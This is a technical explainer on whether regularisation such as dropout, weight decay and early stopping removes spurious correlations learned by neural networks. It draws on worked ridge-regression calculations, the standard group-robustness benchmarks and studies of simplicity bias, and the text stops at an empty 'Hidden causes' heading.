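# Does regularisation such as dropout remove spurious correlations learned by neural networks?

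## What is a spurious correlation, and how is a network's reliance on one measured?

A neural network that classifies images or text learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it, until the outputs match the labels. Training doesn't specify which property of an example the label refers to. If photographs labelled "waterbird" nearly always show water, a network can match most of the labels by detecting water.

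In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in all the situations where people will use the model. For example, waterbirds in the training photos may usually appear against water. The bird is the core feature, which defines the label, and the background is the spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the training data. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses the spurious feature in place of the core feature, such as labelling any bird pictured against water a waterbird. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

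Which feature counts as spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that when the task is to sort bird photographs by habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird is the spurious one.

### Spurious links and chance patterns

Statisticians use "spurious" more broadly. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) starts from the textbook definition, which counts any non-causal correlation as spurious, whether it arises by coincidence or because a third variable drives both quantities. Its example of coincidence is a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears in a new sample.

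More data from the same source usually removes a coincidence of that sort, but it doesn't remove the correlation between waterbirds and water. Suppose a training set has ten photographs and a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the bird faces left. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels by luck, so one of the thousand probably does. With twenty photographs, each feature's chance falls to about one in a million, so almost certainly none of them will match every label. But if 95% of the waterbirds in the source stand in front of water, about 95% of those in a million photographs from that source will too.

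According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, persistent correlations have two origins. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how the data was gathered, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove either kind.

Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" loosely. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, count sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlations, so their usage includes chance patterns. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members.

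### Dropout, weight decay, L1 penalties and early stopping

Regularisation is any change to training meant to narrow the gap between training error and test error. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, recommends regularisation and data augmentation as methods that can help against spurious correlations.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced a version in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* that drops each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time the network processes a training example. At test time all the units are active, so their outgoing weights are halved to compensate for twice as many being on. The method was meant to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several specific other units. A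 large network can fit a small training set in many such ways, and almost all of them do worse on new data than on the training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best published standard network made 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout on the hidden units, combined with a cap on each unit's incoming weights, reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

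Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep counteracting the shrinkage. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes its usual purpose as controlling the growth of weights and preventing overfitting, which means fitting details specific to the training sample. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, which adds a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training loss and is called ridge regression when used in linear regression. The two are not equivalent under Adam, a popular training method that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients. With Adam, an L2 penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than weight decay would, as Loshchilov and Hutter explain in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017).

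An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so weights that contribute little become exactly zero. Statisticians adopted it for regression to select a few useful inputs from many.

Early stopping ends training before the model fits the training data perfectly, commonly when error on held-out examples stops falling. It does not change the loss function. The hope is that the network learns broad patterns before the quirks of individual examples, so that stopping early keeps only the patterns.

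### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary testing can miss a shortcut. Delzer and Bender note that validation and test sets often contain the same correlation as the training set, so average accuracy overstates how well the model will generalise. Researchers therefore divide the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority groups but not in the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is test accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. The counts in this table are invented.

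| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 240 | 234 | 97.5% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

Average accuracy is 96.5% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. A rule that used only the background would get 94% on average and 0% in both minority groups, so average accuracy barely distinguishes a pure shortcut from a fairly good classifier.

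Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. If a test set has 20 photographs of waterbirds on land, one more correct answer raises accuracy on that group by five percentage points. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the validation sets had too few minority examples to choose reliably between models.

### The standard test sets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave three of the usual test sets their present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds, one of the three, by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test set, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure accuracy on. To compute average accuracy,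 they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the model has to predict hair colour. Gender is the spurious feature because few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, the model has to judge whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers tended to use "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" when writing contradictions, so negation words became a cue for contradiction.

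| Test set | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailments with negation) |

All three remain in use, for instance in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

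Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), labels the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flips a random 25% of the labels. Each digit is then coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original set-up had 50,000 training images. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) used two training sets of 30,000 images each and a test set of 10,000.

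On Colored MNIST, standard training, which minimises the average loss over the training set, reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The same kind of network trained on greyscale digits reached 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% maximum for a model that ignores colour, because some labels are flipped. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, so a model could ignore the background and still be right every time. In the Colored MNIST training data, colour predicts the label about 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so a model does better by relying on the shortcut, and a result on one dataset may not hold on the other.

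### Measuring reliance directly

Low worst-group accuracy is a symptom of reliance, and it can have other causes: a network may simply have had too few examples of a group to learn it well. Reliance itself is how far a model's predictions change when only the spurious feature changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) connects this quantity to error. Let $h$ be the model's output, $y$ the true value, and $\bar{h}$ the output averaged over the spurious feature while the core feature stays fixed. Then, over the data that the model meets in deployment,

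$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar{h})^2].$$

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes. The equation holds if, in deployment, the background carries no information about the label beyond what the bird provides. For example, if a waterbird ($y=1$) gets an output of 0.9 on water and 0.5 on land, and the two backgrounds are equally common, the average output is 0.7, which alone would give a squared error of 0.09. The output on each background differs from that average by 0.2, which adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.13.

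The simplest experiment with images is to remove the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same image network on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy on the ordinary images was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively, but on grey it was about 94% for all three. The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well, and the backgrounds caused the gaps of 3, 20 and 56 points between the two tests. However, a blank region is still an input. In a related test with a digit as the spurious feature, they observed that a black patch in place of the digit might pass for a "1", which has fewer white pixels than a "0".

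Text needs other methods, since deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning. *UNMASK* (2026) first screens existing examples that contain the cue but whose true label differs from the one the cue suggests, such as entailments that contain "never", and counts how often the model predicts the cue's label anyway. If that rate is significantly higher than in examples without the cue, it then tests the cue with edited sentences. Gender in a face photograph is even harder to change on its own, so evidence about CelebA relies heavily on group accuracies.

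### What "remove" could mean

Regularisation might change the network, but it does not alter the correlation in the data. "Removing" the correlation from the network could mean at least three things. The network may stop using the cue, so that swapping land for water changes no prediction. It may use the cue less, so that the swap still shifts predictions, but by less. Or the cue may be gone from the network's internal features, the activations in the layers before the output, so that nobody could tell from them whether the photograph showed land or water.

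Researchers check a network's internal features with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A probe's success is poor evidence that the network uses that property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they erased that information from the activations, the model's word predictions stayed 94% correct. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 12%, while erasing an equal number of random directions left it at 56%. So BERT was using parts of speech but apparently not phrase boundaries, at least at that point in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also recommends changing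 or deleting the information and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Spurious features tend to stay readable from a network's internal features. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that networks kept them even after learning the core feature well. But Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found cases where training made features other than the target less readable than in an untrained network. Core features are often readable too. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, could read them from networks after standard training about as well as from networks trained specifically for group robustness, which is why refitting only the last layer can help.

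The difference between a network using a cue and the cue being readable from its features matters most when someone reuses the network. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group using known group labels. The network reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy, a success by the usual measure, but a probe could still predict gender from its features with 92.5% accuracy. When they froze those features and fitted a new output layer on the original biased data, worst-group accuracy was 40.7%, close to the 40.0% they report for standard training. Deng and colleagues note that the probe result alone does not show that the first output layer used gender. Someone who deploys the network unchanged needs it to make little or no use of the cue, while someone who plans to train a new output layer on biased data also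 has reason to want the cue removed from the features.

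## Why would a remedy for overfitting miss a shortcut?

Overfitting and shortcuts add to a model's error in different places. Let $E_{\text{train}}$ be the error on the training set, $E_{\text{fresh}}$ the error on new examples from the same source, and $E_{\text{use}}$ the error on the data that the model meets in deployment. Then

$$E_{\text{use}} = E_{\text{train}} + (E_{\text{fresh}} - E_{\text{train}}) + (E_{\text{use}} - E_{\text{fresh}}).$$

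The first bracket is the gap that overfitting causes and regularisation is meant to narrow. The second bracket is the extra error from moving to data with different correlations, and a shortcut increases it.

If the background matches the bird in 95% of a source's photographs, a rule that labels every bird by its background is wrong on 5% of the training photographs and about 5% of new ones from the same source. The gap between training error and error on new source photographs is therefore close to zero. If half the birds in deployment stand against the other background, the rule is wrong on 50% of them, so the gap between source error and deployment error is 45 percentage points. A regulariser could close the first gap completely and leave the second unchanged.

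It could also change the second gap by accident, because any regulariser affects which rule the network learns. But nothing in its design makes that gap shrink.

### Tuning on ordinary validation data

Practitioners usually choose the strength of a regulariser by accuracy on held-out validation data, which normally comes from the same source as the training data. Such data does contain exceptions to the shortcut, but too few to count for much. The invented test set of 1,000 bird photographs shows the problem. Suppose that training again with a stronger penalty produces a second model:

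| Group | Photographs | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 679 |
| Waterbird on water | 240 | 234 | 229 |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 960 |

Worst-group accuracy has doubled from 40% to 80%, yet average accuracy has fallen by half a point, so someone tuning on the average would keep the original. (Choosing by worst-group accuracy would reverse the decision, but requires group labels.)

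Tuning can fail even when validation accuracy favours the core feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) constructed a dataset in which each example consisted of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of these numbers separated the two classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 determined the label perfectly, but a rule using it needed six thresholds because the classes alternated in seven bands along its range. A network that used any of those 49 could have reached 100% accuracy.

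For each of six network sizes, Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The selected networks scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data and 94.0% to 94.9% on the test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple number among the test examples, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The networks were not using any of the 49 perfectly predictive features, although networks of the same sizes learned them to roughly 100% accuracy once the simple number was removed from the data.

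The experiments excluded weight decay above 0.0005 because it gave 95% accuracy on both training and test data. The stronger weight decay stopped the networks from memorising the noise, which closed the gap between training and test accuracy. But 95% is exactly the accuracy that the simple feature gives on its own, so the networks were very probably still using the shortcut.

### When two features always agree

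If the spurious feature and the core feature agree on every training example, the data contains no information about which one the label refers to.

A spreadsheet could record the bird in one column and the background in another, with +1 in both columns for every waterbird and −1 in both for every landbird. The numbers are the same whichever column comes first, so a training procedure that receives only the numbers must produce the same model for either order, whatever its penalty, dropout rate or stopping time. If that model relies on the first column alone, it is right only when that column records the bird. If it relies on both columns, it relies partly on the background in either order. Statisticians would say that the data does not identify the intended rule.

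In real images the two features differ in size and complexity, so a regulariser affects them differently. An L2 penalty, for instance, pushes the network towards whichever feature fits the labels with smaller weights. That might be the bird, but the penalty depends on how the features appear in the input, not on what the label means. Ye and colleagues call such datasets underspecified: several hypotheses fit equally well, and training finds one of the simplest, which may use the spurious pattern.

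A few disagreeing examples break the tie. A waterbird on land has a label that fits the bird and contradicts the background, so the two columns are no longer interchangeable. How much this helps depends on how much loss is left for the core feature to remove. With two equally common classes, a model that always answers "50%" has a logistic loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ per example. If the background matches the label 95% of the time, a model that uses only the background does best by answering with 95% confidence, and its loss is

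$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.199.$$

So the background alone removes 71% of the loss, and learning to recognise the bird can remove at most the other 29%.

A large network can also remove that 29% by keeping the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. Waterbirds has only 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land. Memorising them is ordinary overfitting, and regularisation makes it harder. The network might then learn to recognise the bird instead, or it might get the exceptions wrong, as the networks with strong weight decay apparently did in the experiment with the 50 numbers. Examples where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree can even favour the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, when colour and shape disagree, the label usually matches the colour.

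### Why the shortcut comes first

Neural networks usually learn simple features before complex ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several earlier works that found this order in models trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Researchers often considered this a strength, since simple rules tend to generalise well to new data from the same source.

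Experiments by Shah and colleagues in 2020 showed how strongly networks can prefer simple features. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They built datasets where the simple feature and the complex features all predicted the label perfectly, then shuffled one kind of feature at a time among the test examples. They measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled every complex feature, even with 249 complex features and one simple one.

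The same happened with images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also varied regularisation on one of their synthetic datasets. The scores stayed at 0.5 and 1.0 with dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10 and L2 penalties of up to 0.01. This is direct evidence that mild regularisation can have no effect on reliance. It isn't strong evidence about dropout in general, because the highest dropout rate was far below the 0.5 that Hinton and colleagues used on hidden units, and because every feature was a perfect predictor, so the networks had no exceptions to learn from.

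Averaging several networks, another common remedy for overfitting, cancels errors that differ from one network to the next, but not the errors that a shared shortcut produces in all of them. On data with many equally simple features and too few training examples, single networks reached about 75% test accuracy. Each relied on different features, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On data with one simple feature that was noisier than before, single networks also reached 75%, but averaging added nothing because they all used that feature and made the same mistakes.

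The other 2020 work, *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature when a more difficult one predicted the label better. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. The difficult feature was an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether inputs differ, so no single input reveals it. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the difficult one. The network was able to learn the difficult feature, since it used that feature when the easy one was almost useless for predicting the label.

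In a related experiment with images, where two features predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. Colour was also the easiest for a linear probe to read from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. A feature that is easy to read before training has an advantage whether or not it is the intended one.

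These were experiments on artificial data, plus a proof by Shah and colleagues for a simplified case in which both features were perfect predictors. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) objected in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field had no general definition of a "feature", and gave a rigorous treatment for networks with one hidden layer.

### A proof for the XOR model

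*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that training can favour a shortcut over the core feature even when some examples contradict the shortcut. In its setting, each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so the core feature is an XOR. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, the minority group. The remaining numbers are random.

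The network has one hidden layer, and SGD trains both layers at once on the logistic loss. Training uses new examples at every step, with no weight decay or dropout.

The theorem applies when exceptions are very rare, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. It also requires suitable settings for the network's width, starting weights, batch size and learning rate. Under those conditions, with high probability, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens after roughly as many steps as the same kind of network would need to learn the XOR without the spurious feature.

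The proof follows the weights through two phases. At the start, the third number alone correlates with the label, while neither of the first two does. Examples whose first number is +1, for instance, are split evenly between the two labels. The weights on both features grow by a similar percentage per step, but the spurious feature also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 inputs, this gives the spurious feature a roughly hundredfold head start.

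In the second phase, the shortcut slows down the learning of the XOR. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ is its margin, the network's output multiplied by the true label. At the start, $\gamma$ is near 0 and this factor is about 0.5. Once the shortcut classifies an example correctly with a margin of 3, the factor is 0.047. The majority examples therefore barely affect the weights, even though they contain the XOR pattern too, and hardly any minority examples are left to exert a strong influence.

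Because the network never sees an example twice, it has nothing to memorise, and its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its loss on fresh data from the same source. It therefore learns the shortcut without overfitting. Early stopping would be particularly unhelpful, since the network learns the shortcut first. However, the theorem does not include a regulariser, so it does not prove that weight decay or dropout would fail here. It also covers only one hidden layer, binary inputs, and a single feature of each kind.

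The outcome can be better if exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with 100 inputs and found that, with enough exceptions, some hidden units learned the XOR at around step 500. The networks eventually classified both groups correctly. The spurious feature's weights shrank, but the feature did not disappear, and separate hidden units came to represent the two features.

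They also analysed a simplified model with a single unit, in which the weight on the core feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

once the spurious weight has settled. This gives a rate of 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. So a few exceptions can be enough, but the rarer they are, the longer the network takes. The simulations also drew new exceptions at every step. A network with a fixed training set sees the same few again and again, and may memorise them first.

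### Patterns in only a few training examples

The shortcuts above were all common in the training data, but a spurious pattern can also be very rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, mention a face classifier whose training set had a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then rated any picture with a pink background as more likely to be Blair. This is much closer to overfitting, because the network has learned a correlation from one training example that would disappear in a larger sample.

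To study such cases, Yang and colleagues planted patterns in three image collections: MNIST, Fashion (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), each with at least 50,000 training images. They chose a target class, such as the digit 0, and added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand of its training images. Some patterns were small marks, and others were random noise spread over the whole image. To measure a network's reliance on the pattern directly, they added the same pattern to test images and calculated a "spurious score", the share of test images for which the pattern raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than 10 percentage points.

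One to three planted examples of the strongest noise pattern were enough to raise the score significantly in all three collections. Weaker patterns generally scored lower. Natural cues could have a similar effect. Nine trials used photographs in which a setting such as autumn or grass appeared with only one class of object. In five of these trials, ten training examples were enough to change the predictions significantly.

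Yang and colleagues then tried three regularisers: weight decay, random noise added to the input images, and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. At well-chosen strengths, weight decay and input noise both lowered the spurious score. They also improved accuracy on test images that carried the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Gradient clipping did not help without reducing accuracy. None of the three removed the correlation completely. Another 70 passes through the training data without the planted examples did not remove it completely either.

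Regularisation seems to work better on rare patterns than on common ones, where Shah and colleagues saw no change. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different data, networks and penalties. The published curves also average over networks with 1 to 100 planted examples, so they do not show whether the benefit shrinks as the pattern becomes more common.

There is a good reason to expect that it would. Yang and colleagues suggest that weight decay discourages a network from putting weight on features that seldom occur. A model with one weight makes the point. Suppose a pattern appears in a fraction $p$ of the training examples, and a weight of 1 would fit those examples exactly. With squared error and an L2 penalty of strength $\alpha$, training minimises

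$$p(1-w)^2 + \alpha w^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{p}{p+\alpha}.$$

The penalty on a weight depends only on its size, but the benefit is proportional to $p$, the fraction of images that contain the pattern. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the penalty shrinks the weight for a pattern in 3 of 60,000 images to about 0.05, but leaves the weight for a pattern in half the images almost unchanged, at 0.998.

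Even the rare pattern has a nonzero weight, and a strong pattern needs less weight to change a prediction. Across the seven patterns Yang and colleagues tested, the correlation between a pattern's size and its average spurious score ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the image collection.

Input noise makes the planted pattern harder to distinguish from random variation, but it also blurs the core feature. In the linear model that Yang and colleagues analysed, added noise reduced reliance on the pattern but lowered accuracy on both clean images and images containing the pattern. An L2 penalty in that model shrank the weight on the core feature as well as the weight on the pattern. It improved accuracy while reducing reliance on the pattern only for some combinations of the pattern's rarity, its strength, and the noise in the core feature.

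Ordinary validation data is also a poor guide here. The MNIST networks in the main experiment had between 0 and 5,000 planted examples, and all of them scored between 97.6% and 98.3% on clean test images. Someone who saw only this accuracy could not tell which networks had learned the pattern, or whether the regulariser was strong enough to suppress it.

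## What does weight decay do to the weight on a spurious feature?

This question is easiest to answer for linear regression, because its trained weights have an exact formula. Let $x$ be the core feature, $s$ the spurious feature and $y$ the label, all with mean zero. The model predicts $\theta_x x + \theta_s s$. Increasing $s$ by one unit with $x$ fixed changes the prediction by $\theta_s$, so $\theta_s$ measures how much the model relies on the spurious feature.

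With unlimited data, squared error and an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta_x x-\theta_s s)^2\big] + \lambda(\theta_x^2+\theta_s^2).$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each weight is zero. Taking the two derivatives and halving them gives

$$(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\lambda)\,\theta_x + \mathrm{Cov}(x,s)\,\theta_s = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y),$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)\,\theta_x + (\mathrm{Var}(s)+\lambda)\,\theta_s = \mathrm{Cov}(s,y).$$

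In matrix form, this is $(\Sigma+\lambda I)\theta = c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ lists each feature's covariance with the label. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same solution for a finite sample, with sums over the training examples in place of the covariances.

### A core feature that fixes the label

Suppose the label equals the core feature, much as the bird determines the label in Waterbirds. Both features have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The covariances with the label are then 1 and 0.9, and the solution is

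$$\theta_x = \frac{\lambda+0.19}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81}, \qquad \theta_s = \frac{0.9\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81}.$$

The last two columns of the table give the mean squared error on new data from the same source and on data where the spurious feature varies independently of everything else. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

| $\lambda$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share of total weight | Error, same source | Error, correlation broken |
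|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 24% | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 43% | 0.154 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 47% | 0.720 | 0.843 |

Without weight decay, the model gives the spurious feature no weight, but any positive penalty gives it some. As $\lambda$ increases, the spurious weight rises to a peak of 0.313 near $\lambda=0.44$ and then falls, but only because all the weights are shrinking. Its share of the total weight keeps rising, towards 47%. At $\lambda=0.1$ the damage is easy to miss, because the error on data from the same source as the training data is only 0.015, about an eighth of the error when the correlation breaks.

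Decay has this effect because two moderate weights cost less than one large one. Moving from weights of (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.68. With $\lambda=0.1$, that saves 0.032 in penalty. The two features are so similar that the predictions barely suffer: the squared error rises by only 0.008. (An L1 penalty would save nothing here, because 0.8 and 0.2 still add up to 1.)

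The same calculation can be done with the sum and difference of the two features. The ideal weights (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The data has variance 1.9 along the sum direction and 0.1 along the difference direction. Ridge regression multiplies the weight along a direction with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the model therefore keeps 95% of the sum component but only 50% of the difference component, which gives a core weight of $(0.95+0.50)/2=0.725$ and a spurious weight of $(0.95-0.50)/2=0.225$. The model uses the background because the penalty shrinks the difference component more than the sum component, so the two no longer cancel on the spurious feature.

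Relying on a spurious feature does not always change a classification. If both features are +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of its output, the core feature in this example still determines every prediction, because its weight is always larger. But photographs contain more than one cue. Suppose a second spurious feature also matches the label 95% of the time, with exceptions independent of the first's. The weights are then proportional to $\lambda+0.19$ for the core feature and $0.9\lambda$ for each spurious feature. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.24, the two spurious features together outweigh the core feature, and the model misclassifies the one training example in 400 where both disagree with it. Without the penalty, the same model would classify every training example correctly.

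### A noisy core feature

Weight decay has the opposite effect when the spurious feature is the better predictor. Suppose the label has variance 1 and each feature is the label plus independent noise, where the noise has variance 1 in the core feature and 0.25 in the spurious one. The core feature then has variance 2 and the spurious feature has variance 1.25. Each feature has covariance 1 with the other and with the label.

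| $\lambda$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share of total weight | Error, same source | Error, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 80% | 0.167 | 1.278 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.348 | 62% | 0.267 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.082 | 52% | 0.716 | 0.867 |

Here the unpenalised model puts four times as much weight on the spurious feature as on the core feature. When the correlation breaks, it does worse than a model that always predicts zero. A penalty of 1 roughly halves the spurious weight and raises the core weight a little. The error under the broken correlation falls to 0.811. The lowest error any penalty achieves is about 0.77, near $\lambda=2$. A model that used only the core feature, with a weight of 0.5, would have an error of 0.5, so decay helps but cannot reach the solution that ignores the spurious feature.

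Colored MNIST is closer to this second calculation, because colour predicts the training label better than shape does. The two calculations use the same penalty but differ in how much the spurious feature adds to the prediction once the model has the core feature.

### Large penalties and the scale of a feature

As $\lambda$ grows, the two examples converge on similar behaviour. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the entries of $\Sigma$, the equation $(\Sigma+\lambda I)\theta=c$ becomes approximately $\lambda\theta=c$, so

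$$\theta \approx \frac{c}{\lambda}.$$

In the limit of large $\lambda$, each weight is proportional to that feature's own covariance with the label, which is nonzero for a spurious feature almost by definition. The weights no longer depend on the correlation between the features, which is needed to determine that the background adds nothing once the bird is known. The ratio of spurious weight to core weight approaches 0.9 in the example with the exact core feature and 1 in the example with the noisy one. For finite $\lambda$, the spurious weight is zero only with the exact core feature and $\lambda=0$.

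The scale of a feature also matters, because the penalty applies to the weight and not to the feature's effect on the output. In the earlier example with the exact core feature and $\lambda=0.1$, suppose the spurious feature is recorded in units that make its values ten times smaller. The model then needs a weight ten times larger to get the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times larger. The spurious feature's effect on the output falls from 0.225 to 0.008, and the core weight rises from 0.725 to 0.903. If the values are ten times larger instead, the spurious feature's effect rises to 0.309.

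*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately shrinks the directions of a network's internal features that distinguish one training environment from another. A classifier then needs larger weights to use those directions, which an L2 penalty discourages, so it shifts weight to the core features. The method needs information about environments, which weight decay alone does not provide. In photographs of birds, the background often fills more of the frame than the bird, so without this rescaling the background features may well have the larger scale, and weight decay would then favour the shortcut.

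There are also spurious features that ridge regression suppresses well, namely those that vary little. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear probes, and called a direction in a network's activations spurious if it helps the probe predict a quantity but the network doesn't use it. For $n$ examples and uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

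where cov is the direction's covariance with the target and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Sampling noise gives even an irrelevant direction a small covariance, and dividing by a tiny variance can make the weight enormous. A penalty puts a floor under the denominator.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, by fitting probes for people's birth years to 8,000 prompts. They then copied one person's value along the probe's direction into the activations for another. With an unpenalised probe, the copying had practically no effect. The squared error between the model's predicted decade and the donor's was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. The best ridge penalty reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained for the purpose, and larger penalties increased it again. As with the rare planted patterns that Yang and colleagues studied, the penalty acted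 on patterns with little variance, which do not include a background that varies as much as the object.

### Hidden causes

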